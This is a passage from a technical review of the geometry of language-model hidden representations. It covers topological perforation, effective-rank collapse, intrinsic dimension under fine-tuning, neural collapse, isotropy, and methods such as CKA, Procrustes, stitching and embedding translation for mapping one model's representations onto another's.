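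Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024) made a much stronger change in *Hidden Holes* by destroying the structure of the text. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on English, German and Japanese, and on two synthetic corpora of randomly drawn words. One kept the word frequencies of natural text, and in the other all words were equally likely. Both matched the natural corpora in vocabulary, number of sentences and sentence lengths.

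The researchers did not measure dimension or isotropy. They counted the holes in the cloud formed by the hidden representations of each sentence's tokens. A ring has one loop, a hollow sphere has one cavity, and the surface of a doughnut has two independent loops and one cavity. Their score, called perforation, is

$$\phi=H_1\ln 2+H_2\ln 3+H_3\ln 5+\dots$$

where $H_1$ is the number of loops, $H_2$ the number of cavities, and so on with holes of higher dimension and the next prime numbers. A ring scores 0.7 and a doughnut's surface 2.5. A straight line and a solid ball both score 0, although one has a single dimension and the other has three.

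The perforation of hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens in LSTMs trained on natural languages, but stayed near zero in those trained on random words, even when the word frequencies were natural. Frequencies alone were therefore not enough to produce the holes. A network trained on randomly drawn words doesn't need to track context, because the best prediction is the same whatever came before. Random words also lack the co-occurrence patterns to which Karkada and colleagues attributed circles and curves.

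However, some of the difference may not come from learning. The input embeddings of the networks trained on natural languages initially scored in the mid-teens and fell to near zero, while those of the networks trained on random words scored zero from the start. Untrained embeddings contain no information about the training text, so unless the first measurement came after some training, something else must have differed between the runs or between the measured sentences. The high initial scores also suggest that randomly placed vectors can form many holes, so a high score does not necessarily indicate linguistic structure.

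Fitz and colleagues found a different pattern in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, where perforation dropped early in training and then stayed low on both natural and random text. They concluded that transformers lack the structure that let LSTMs distinguish the two. But they trained LSTMs on random text, whereas they only ran the released Pythia models on it. Those models were trained on the Pile, which is much larger than the corpora used for the LSTMs. The contrast could come from the architecture, the amount of training text, or the difference between training a model on random text and only running it on that text.

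### The same network with two starting points

An experiment with time series separates the effect of a network's starting weights from the effect of the data it is then trained on. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to predict numerical sequences. They divided the range of values into 1,024 intervals and treated each as a token. One copy of the network started with random weights and the other with weights from language pretraining. Both copies used the same architecture, data, loss and type of optimiser.

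At each checkpoint, they computed the centred effective rank of the hidden states in all 28 layers, leaving out the first position to avoid its massive activation. These are averages over the layers, measured on numerical sequences:

| Starting weights | Effective rank at the start | Effective rank during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 440 | fell to about 10 within 500 steps |
| Pretrained on language | about 50 | fell gradually to about 27 |

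During training, rank collapsed in nearly all layers together in the network that started with random weights. The pretrained network lost rank in its early and late layers but gained it in layers 8 to 17. Roger and colleagues describe the random network as nearly isotropic at first, although its effective rank at that point, 440, was less than half its width of 1,024.

The early collapse resembles those that Billa found in small models and Li and colleagues found in released ones. Here, however, the training data were numbers instead of language, and the loss penalised errors in predicted quantiles, such as the median, instead of using cross-entropy. An early fall in rank therefore requires neither language nor cross-entropy. The rising learning rate at the start of training is not enough to cause a sharp fall, since the pretrained network went through the same kind of warm-up without one.

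The results don't show that language itself caused the difference. Pretraining on code or music might have had the same effect, and language pretraining also changes the size of the weights and the balance between layers. Roger and colleagues used only one architecture and one collection of time series. Pretraining a copy on shuffled text, or giving the random weights the same scale in each layer as the trained ones, would help separate what the network learned from the side effects of training.

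The test data also had a large effect on effective rank. Before training on time series, the pretrained network had an effective rank of about 165 on Wikipedia text and 50 on numerical sequences. After training, its effective rank on text was only about 25, and it was much worse at predicting text.

### Dimension falls on the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can also lower intrinsic dimension for one kind of text and leave it nearly unchanged for others. *Less is More* (2025) reports experiments with RoBERTa, an encoder trained to fill in hidden words. The researchers fine-tuned it with the same objective on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel. They then took 60,000 token vectors from the last layer and estimated the dimension around each one by applying the two-nearest-neighbour estimator to its 128 nearest neighbours.

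Fine-tuning on MultiWOZ lowered the average dimension on new MultiWOZ conversations by 1.19 times the standard deviation across tokens. The corresponding differences were 0.08 on Reddit comments and 0.1 on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on Reddit comments instead lowered the dimension on Reddit and hardly changed it on MultiWOZ. A general effect of further training would not depend on the text in this way. The two models also processed the same test sentences, so a difference in vocabulary can't explain the fall.

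GPT-2 medium showed a similar fall on its fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia, its dimension on MultiWOZ and Reddit was slightly higher than before. Training data can therefore change local geometry selectively when the architecture, starting weights and type of loss are held fixed. These experiments don't show which property of the data matters. Either the topics of the MultiWOZ conversations or their narrow range of phrases could have lowered the dimension. Fine-tuning on the same conversations with shuffled words would separate the two effects.

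Continued training can also raise the dimension. When the researchers trained BERT to recognise emotions in conversations, the average dimension fell from 9.9 to about 7.3 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 over later passes. As the dimension rose, the loss kept falling on the training data but increased on new conversations, because the model was overfitting, or memorising details that don't carry over to new examples. The pattern held on average over four random seeds.

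*Less is More* also estimates intrinsic dimension for a small transformer trained from scratch on addition modulo 197 instead of language. The network had two layers and a width of 128. When trained on more than 20% of all possible sums, it first memorised them and much later learned to solve new ones, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The average dimension on the training data rose at first, then fell when accuracy on new sums began to improve. When trained on only 10% or 15% of the sums, the network never learned to solve new ones, and the dimension rose and then stayed nearly flat.

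The experiment held the architecture and optimiser fixed, used five seeds per setting, and compared networks that all solved their training sums almost perfectly. The fall in dimension therefore reflects how the networks solved the task, not how well they fitted the training data. The researchers describe the fall as a way to predict grokking, but it coincided with the start of the improvement, so the experiment provides little evidence that the fall gives early warning.

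### The geometry an ideal classifier would learn

Predicting the next token is a form of classification, with one class for each vocabulary token. In ordinary classifiers, training far beyond the point where all training examples are correct often leads to neural collapse. All inputs of one class end up with nearly the same final vector. After centring, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the classifier's weight vectors line up with them. With K classes, the cosine similarity between any two centred class means is

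$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

This arrangement needs K − 1 dimensions and spreads the variance evenly over them. With 10 balanced classes, the centred cloud has an average cosine near 0 and an effective rank of 9, which is low for a network with 768 coordinates. Neural collapse therefore removes variation within classes and can produce a low effective rank, but it does not produce a narrow cone.

Language models can't reach this state. GPT-2 small would need about 50,000 dimensions for its vocabulary but has only 768. The same context can also have several correct continuations. After "the glass is", the next word might be "full" in one text and "empty" in another, but the hidden representation is the same both times, so it cannot equal two different class means. Word frequencies are also very uneven, and most language models pass through their training text only a few times.

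In *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), Wu and Papyan asked whether language models move towards neural collapse. They trained small transformers on simple children's stories and varied the width, the depth and the number of passes through the data. Larger models and longer training brought the geometry closer to neural collapse, which was associated with better predictions on new text. The kind of data and the loss stayed fixed, but size and training length could explain most of the association because both improve predictions anyway. Wu and Papyan also found some evidence of a relationship that did not depend on scale, but this shows at most that tighter clusters accompany better predictions. Such clusters could still share a strong common offset, because neural collapse describes class means only after centring.

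### Changing isotropy on purpose

If a narrow cone or low effective rank harmed language models, restoring isotropy should help. Ding and colleagues found that the gains were often too small to be statistically significant, according to a summary by Kulkarni and colleagues. But the models in such tests had already learned to work with anisotropic vectors, so the results don't rule out a benefit from isotropy throughout pretraining.

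In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2024), Rudman and Eickhoff added a term to the fine-tuning loss and used it to both raise and lower a version of IsoScore, a measure of isotropy. On most of the tasks and models they tested, performance improved when they made the representations less isotropic. Within each comparison, the pretrained model and the task stayed the same. But the term also constrains fine-tuning in general, and constraints can reduce overfitting whatever geometry they favour.

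Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh proposed a reason in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, also from 2024. They argued that isotropy is incompatible with clusters, and that it therefore gets in the way of classification. A short calculation shows when this is true. Suppose that the vectors fall into K clusters and have the same variance v in all d directions. The centred cluster means span at most K − 1 dimensions, so the variance between clusters is at most (K − 1)v, while the total variance is dv. The share of variance that separates the clusters is therefore at most

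$$\frac{K-1}{d}$$

For a task with two classes, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, this is 0.13% at a width of 768. Perfect isotropy would therefore prevent each class from forming a compact cluster. But classification doesn't always need compact clusters. A linear classifier could separate the two classes without error if, for example, the first coordinate were 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, while the other 767 coordinates varied independently with a variance of 1.

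The bound does not constrain next-token prediction. With 50,000 possible tokens and 768 dimensions, (K − 1)/d is far above 1, so tight clusters can be spread evenly over all directions. This may help explain why less isotropy improved fine-tuning on tasks with a few classes, while the dispersion loss of Liu and colleagues, which pushes vectors apart, improved average scores on language tests. The methods also differ in that the first changes how variance is spread around the mean and the second changes the angles between vectors.

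If researchers can change a geometric property with little loss of performance, its original value was not necessary for good performance. Such results are strong evidence against the claim that language models need their representations to lie in a narrow cone. They are weaker evidence about what training produces by default, because a pattern can appear in nearly every model just because the ordinary loss doesn't penalise it. Fine-tuning experiments are also limited because they start from a pretrained model, which may keep most of its earlier structure while the measured score changes.

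Intrinsic dimension needs a separate test because a loss term, like the matrix A, can change the angles or variance of the vectors without changing the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. To find out whether low intrinsic dimension is necessary, researchers could train otherwise identical models from random weights, use a loss term based on the distances between neighbours to raise the estimated dimension by different amounts, and compare how well the models predict new text.

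## Mapping one model's representations onto another's

An invertible matrix can remove a narrow cone from a model's representations without changing any prediction, so a geometric difference between a small and a large model may be only a change of coordinates. To test this, researchers run both models on the same texts and look for a map that turns one model's vectors into the other's.

### Maps between spaces of different width

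Let X be the centred table of a small model's hidden representations, with N rows and $d_A$ columns, and Y the table for a larger model, with $d_B$ columns. Row i of both tables belongs to the same token of the same text. The least-squares map is the matrix P that minimises the sum of squared errors:

$$\lVert XP-Y\rVert_F^2,\qquad P=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

The explained variance, R², is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the total $\lVert Y\rVert_F^2$. Any invertible linear change of X leaves R² the same, because P can undo it. Stretching one coordinate of Y changes R², because errors in that coordinate then count for more. The mapped vectors span at most $d_A$ dimensions of the larger space.

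An orthogonal map, also called a Procrustes map, minimises the same error but must preserve all lengths and angles. If $d_A\le d_B$, this means that $QQ^\top=I$. The error is then

$$\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y)$$

and only the last term depends on Q. The best choice is $Q=UV^\top$, where $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition.

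A least-squares map and an orthogonal map can fit the same pair of representations very differently. Suppose X has equal variance in 100 directions, and Y is a copy of X with one coordinate multiplied by 30. That coordinate holds 90% of Y's variance, and the participation ratio drops from 100 for X to 1.23 for Y. A least-squares map from X to Y still explains all of Y's variance, but the best orthogonal map explains only 17%, even with a free choice of overall scale.

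In stitching, researchers run the first model up to some layer, map its vectors into the second model's space, and run the second model's remaining layers on the result. The next-token loss then measures how well those layers can predict from the mapped vectors.

### Scores that learn no full map

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two spaces without fitting a map. As *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) explains, we can measure the similarity of every pair of examples within each space and then compare the two tables of similarities. With dot products as the similarity, the score is

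$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

and it ranges from 0 to 1.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead finds the direction in each space along which the two sets of coordinates correlate most strongly, then repeats this for further uncorrelated directions. SVCCA discards the weakest principal directions of both tables, runs CCA on the rest, and averages the correlations. An invertible linear change leaves the result unaffected only if it doesn't alter which directions SVCCA keeps, although *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) describes SVCCA as unaffected by any such change.

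| Method | What it optimises or compares | Changes that leave the result the same |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | squared error in Y | any invertible linear change of X; rotation or uniform scaling of Y |
| Orthogonal map | squared error, with lengths and angles fixed | rotation of either space |
| CKA | dot products between pairs of examples | rotation or uniform scaling of either space |
| CCA | correlations along matched directions | any invertible linear change of either space |
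| Mutual nearest neighbours | share of neighbours that two spaces have in common | any change that keeps the order of distances |

Making a similarity score invariant to more transformations does not always improve it. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that batch normalisation applies an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour, so it is unclear whether a score should ignore such maps.

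### Explaining 90% of the variance and losing everything else

Two models might each have representations with 100 principal directions, where one direction carries 90% of the variance and the other 99 share the rest equally. If the dominant direction encodes the same quantity in both models and the other 99 are unrelated, a map between the models' representations can recover only the dominant direction.

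| Score | Original variances | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by least squares | 90% | 1% |
| CKA | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Average canonical correlation, all directions | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Whitening rescales the principal directions so that they all have the same variance. CKA is even more misleading than explained variance here because it squares the variances. SVCCA's score depends on its cut-off, and is 1 if the first step keeps 90% of the variance but 0.011 if it keeps 99%.

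The lost directions may be ones the receiving model uses to make its predictions. If it uses one of them to distinguish "cup" from "glass", the mapped vector is the same in both cases, and the model can do no better than give each word a probability of one half. Its loss on that token is then ln 2, or about 0.69, instead of near 0. The removal experiments by Li and colleagues showed that this is a realistic danger.

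If both models have massive activations, a map that distinguishes only first tokens from other tokens may also explain most of the variance.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Without centring, a map can look accurate by predicting only Y's common offset, which carries no information about individual tokens. Whitening keeps a few dominant directions from determining the result, but it also weights directions that contain only noise as heavily as useful ones. A careful comparison therefore includes results both with and without whitening.

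Shuffling the rows of Y, so that each vector of X has the wrong partner, shows what score to expect by chance. For random data, a least-squares map explains about $d_A/(N-1)$ of the variance in the data used to fit it, which is 75% for a width of 768 and 1,024 tokens. Researchers should therefore test the map on new texts. CKA has a similar problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proved that the expected squared size of the covariance between two unrelated round clouds is $d_Ad_B/(N-1)$, not zero. Extending the calculation to clouds with any spectrum and the same participation ratio γ gives

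$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+N}$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated round clouds have a raw CKA of about 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. If their participation ratio is only 20, the raw CKA is about 0.02 at any width. Two pairs of models can therefore differ in raw CKA only because one pair has more evenly spread representations.

An untrained network is a necessary baseline because it receives the same tokens as the trained one. If a token's identity accounts for 60% of the variance in Y, a map from random features could explain up to 60% without capturing anything the models learned. A finer shuffle, which exchanges vectors only between occurrences of the same token, also addresses this because it removes information about context but keeps information about the token.

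Finally, performance after transfer tests whether the map recovered the directions that matter for prediction. The map should be linear, or at least simple, because a powerful map could perform some of the second model's computation itself.

### Stitching small models to larger ones

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained one map up to the larger model, $T_\uparrow$, and one down to the smaller, $T_\downarrow$, each consisting of a matrix and a constant vector. For the hidden representations $h_A$ and $h_B$ of the same token, the objective was

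$$\lVert T_\uparrow h_A-h_B\rVert^2+\lVert T_\downarrow h_B-h_A\rVert^2+\alpha\big(\lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow h_A-h_A\rVert^2+\lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow h_B-h_B\rVert^2\big)$$

with each error averaged over coordinates and α set to 1. The last two terms encourage the maps to undo each other. The maps never trained on next-token loss, which makes that loss an independent test.

The researchers picked a layer of the smaller model, then chose the layer of the larger one with the highest SVCCA score. This paired layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 4 of Pythia-160M, layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 180,000 samples of web text and measured these losses on 1,000 others:

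| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the stitches preserve a great deal. Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to the original performance and limited by the smaller model. That description is fair for GPT-2, where the small-to-large stitch predicted about as well as GPT-2 small alone. In the other two families, the stitched network was clearly worse than either original model. For Gemma, its perplexity was more than twice that of the 2B model. The gap looks smaller in the reported figure, a 39% increase in loss over the 9B model.

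The round trips instead measure how much a model's loss rises when its representations are mapped into the other model's space and back. Going from the small model to the large one and back raised the loss by less than 1%, but a wider space can hold every coordinate of a narrower one even if the models have nothing in common. The opposite trip is more informative about the larger model, GPT-2 medium. Its loss rose little when its 1,024 coordinates were mapped to 768 and back, so most of the information its later layers use from that point fits in a 768-dimensional subspace. But the mapping objective directly rewards this compression, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses the same subspace.

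Chen and colleagues also transferred sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden representation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers use these directions as candidates for interpretable features. Without further training, the transferred autoencoder left 39% of the variance unexplained in GPT-2 medium and 42% in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 11% and 21% in the smaller models. Although it explained slightly more variance in GPT-2 medium than in Gemma, it raised the next-token loss more (0.96 versus 0.85), so explained variance did not correctly rank the two transfers by their effect on prediction. The transferred autoencoders were still useful as starting points for training, which in Pythia took 30–50% less computation to reach a high explained variance.

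Some directions transferred better than others. Classifiers trained on Pythia-70M worked on Pythia-160M for most of eight datasets, but did poorly on programming code and on identifying languages. The researchers also transferred steering vectors, which they added to hidden representations to change the language of a response. In Gemma 2 9B, a vector from the 2B model produced German in 83% of responses, almost as often as the larger model's own vector (85%). For Greek, the rates were 4% and 87%. Transfer worked better for languages that were common in web text, the kind of text the researchers had used to train the maps. For French, the transferred vector succeeded in 69% of responses and the larger model's own vector in 9%, so the larger model's vector was a poor baseline.

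The paired models came from the same family and used the same tokeniser, so the experiment can't separate the effects of architecture and shared training text. A stitch from a randomly initialised copy of the smaller model would show how much of the transfer depends on learned features.

### Pythia layers settle at different speeds

CKA can also compare one model with itself at different points in training. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) does this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It compares the outputs of each attention and feed-forward layer at each checkpoint with the same layer's outputs at the end of training.

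After 20% of training, the average CKA in the 2.8B model was 0.8 for feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention. In the two smallest models it was around 0.5. Early layers settled sooner than late ones in models of every size, and the larger models had higher averages because more of their late layers settled early.

"Convergence" here means that each model approaches its own final state. The researchers did not compare the layers of a small model with those of a large one, so two models could both converge quickly to completely different representations. CKA can also be high when only the strongest directions have stabilized. Repeating the measurement without first tokens would show whether massive activations contribute to the apparent stability.

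Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that layers whose weights had a higher effective rank tended to converge earlier, especially in attention. They describe this as a correlation and leave open whether raising the rank would speed up convergence.

### Shared predictions and shared hidden geometry

Because hidden coordinates are partly arbitrary, Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared models by their predictions. The Fisher–Rao distance between two next-token distributions p and q is

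$$D(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_t\sqrt{p_tq_t}$$

For each model, Picozzi computed this distance between every pair of contexts, then calculated the rank correlation between one model's distances and another's. This comparison doesn't require a map between the models or a common vocabulary, and changing a model's hidden coordinates doesn't affect it as long as the predictions stay the same.

Across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and recurrent networks, the average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between predictions. For distances between hidden representations, it was 0.62 in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last. The models are therefore more alike in which contexts lead to similar predictions than in which contexts have nearby hidden vectors.

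High agreement between predictions is unsurprising, since two perfect models of the same language would make identical predictions even if their hidden representations had different effective ranks. An experiment with artificial languages supports this explanation. When Picozzi trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on pairs of languages with known next-token probabilities, the output geometry depended almost entirely on the language rather than the architecture.

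Picozzi fitted a formula with six variance and covariance terms on half of the contexts and used it to predict the agreement between models on the other half, with a median error of 0.009. This shows that agreement is stable across contexts, but not that the formula can predict it for an unseen pair of models, because the terms come from the same models. In a tougher test, Picozzi used only token probabilities and unembedding vectors to predict how strongly different directions affect a model's output, covering 64 new contexts in nine models, before computing the exact values. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23. They describe sensitivity at the output, which can follow the same law in two models whose hidden representations vary along different numbers of directions.

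There is also some evidence of transfer. A linear classifier of eight semantic categories was 66% accurate when Picozzi transferred it to another model, compared with 72% on the model it was trained on and 12.5% by guessing. Classification into such broad categories requires the models to share much less detail than next-token prediction does.

### Translation without matching pairs

All the maps so far require vectors of the same texts from both models. Without pairs, optimal transport looks for a table of weights $T_{ij}$ that says how much of point i in one cloud to match with point j in the other. Ordinary optimal transport minimises the cost of moving between matched points, which requires a common space. For spaces of different width, the Gromov–Wasserstein method compares distances within each cloud:

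$$\min_T\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D^A_{ik}-D^B_{jl}\big)^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{kl}$$

Here $D^A_{ik}$ is the distance between points i and k in the first cloud. Rotating or shifting either cloud doesn't change the distances within it, so the result stays the same. The method can fail if a cloud is too symmetrical. If the months form a perfectly regular circle, for example, matching each month to the next one fits as well as matching it to itself.

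Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained neural networks to translate between text-embedding models, which produce one vector per text. The translator, vec2vec, learned from a million texts for each model, with no text in common. Training rewards translated vectors that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and penalises errors when a vector is translated to the other model's space and back. It also keeps the pairwise dot products of translated vectors consistent with those in the target space. Without the dot-product requirement, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to zero for one pair of models.

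| From Granite to | Cosine with correct vector, vec2vec | Correct match among 8,192, vec2vec | Cosine, optimal transport | Correct match, optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.70 | 0% |
| E5 | 0.85 | 98% | 0.83 | 0% |

The E5 row shows why vectors need centring before their cosine similarity is measured. Optimal transport reached a cosine of 0.83 without finding the right texts. By the formula for A, the cosine between a typical vector and the mean vector is about √A. Parupudi found an average cosine of 0.70 for E5-large, a bigger version of the model, and √0.70 is about 0.84. Returning the mean vector for every text would therefore score about as well as optimal transport did.

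Translation also worked between embeddings of 768 and 2,560 dimensions, finding the correct match among 1,024 candidates about 90% of the time. It was much less reliable on unfamiliar text. From GTR to E5, accuracy fell from 84% on Wikipedia-based text to 1% on medical records. The records may be harder to tell apart, but that can't fully explain the drop, because GTE and E5, which share a backbone, produced vectors that matched for 98% of the records without translation. Translating with vec2vec lowered this to 54%, so it damaged an existing match.

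Training was also unstable. Only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within ten passes through the data when the models had unrelated backbones, compared with 14 of 15 when the backbones were related. Jha and colleagues selected the best of several runs for their main results.

They regard the results as strong support for a universal geometry of text representations. The successful translations show that some pairs of embedding models share enough structure to align without examples. But developers train such models to place texts with similar meanings close together, and ordinary language models don't learn to do this for every token's hidden representation. The translator is also non-linear, so its success doesn't imply that the clouds have the same shape or dimension.

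### The convergence hypothesis and its critics

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between data points in their representations become more alike, even though one kind of model receives images and the other text. Strong convergence would be a reason to expect small models to approach the geometry of larger ones as they improve.

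Gröger and colleagues object that larger models would look more similar even by chance. Wider representations have higher CKA scores by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, while two 32-layer models have 1,024. The researchers shuffled how inputs were paired between the two models, repeated the entire search over layers, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

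Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 with a Procrustes score. With mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between inputs.

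*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions how much even the neighbour result shows. In a collection of only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% and may have little in common with it. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between image and text neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The overlap stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. They infer that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Agreement between the two kinds of model had increased with language ability, but this trend levelled off for newer models.

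Agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable in the larger collection, so this objection is weaker against similarity between small and large language models than against convergence across images and text.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on covariance can't establish what a representation is about, because they can't distinguish a feature of the world from anything else that reliably occurs with it. Two models' representations could match because both models learned the same accidental correlation from their training text. This limits claims that the models represent a shared reality, but it doesn't make a map between them less useful.

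### Equal dimension, equal shape and usable transfer

Two models' representations can have the same dimension and still have nothing in common. If one model's 20 strongest directions encode topic and another's encode grammar, the effective ranks may match, but no map can recover one set of directions from the other. The mapping experiments don't test for equal dimension, because their scores don't require the two models' representations to have the same effective rank or intrinsic dimension. It remains unproven that the representations of small and large models have equal dimension.

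Equal shape is a stronger property because distances and angles between corresponding points must match, so the labels matter. Two models could both arrange the months in a circle, one in calendar order and the other at random. Without labels, the two sets of points would look identical, but January would be opposite July in only one of them. The evidence for equal shape is partial. Picozzi's correlation of 0.62 means distances in the middle layers of different models are related but far from identical. Chen and colleagues allowed their maps to stretch directions, so a good stitch doesn't require equal shape. Fitting an orthogonal map to the same pairs of models would test for equal shape.

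The evidence best supports the claim that representations transfer usefully between models. Within one model family, a linear map lets a larger model continue from a smaller one's middle layer. The larger model's predictions are then far better than chance, though a substantial gap remains in two of the three pairs. Such a map can work even if the models have different effective ranks, for example when one model's cloud of representations is a stretched copy of the other's. A researcher can therefore try to carry a classifier or steering vector from a small model to a larger one in the same family, but the small model's narrow cone or effective rank may not carry over.
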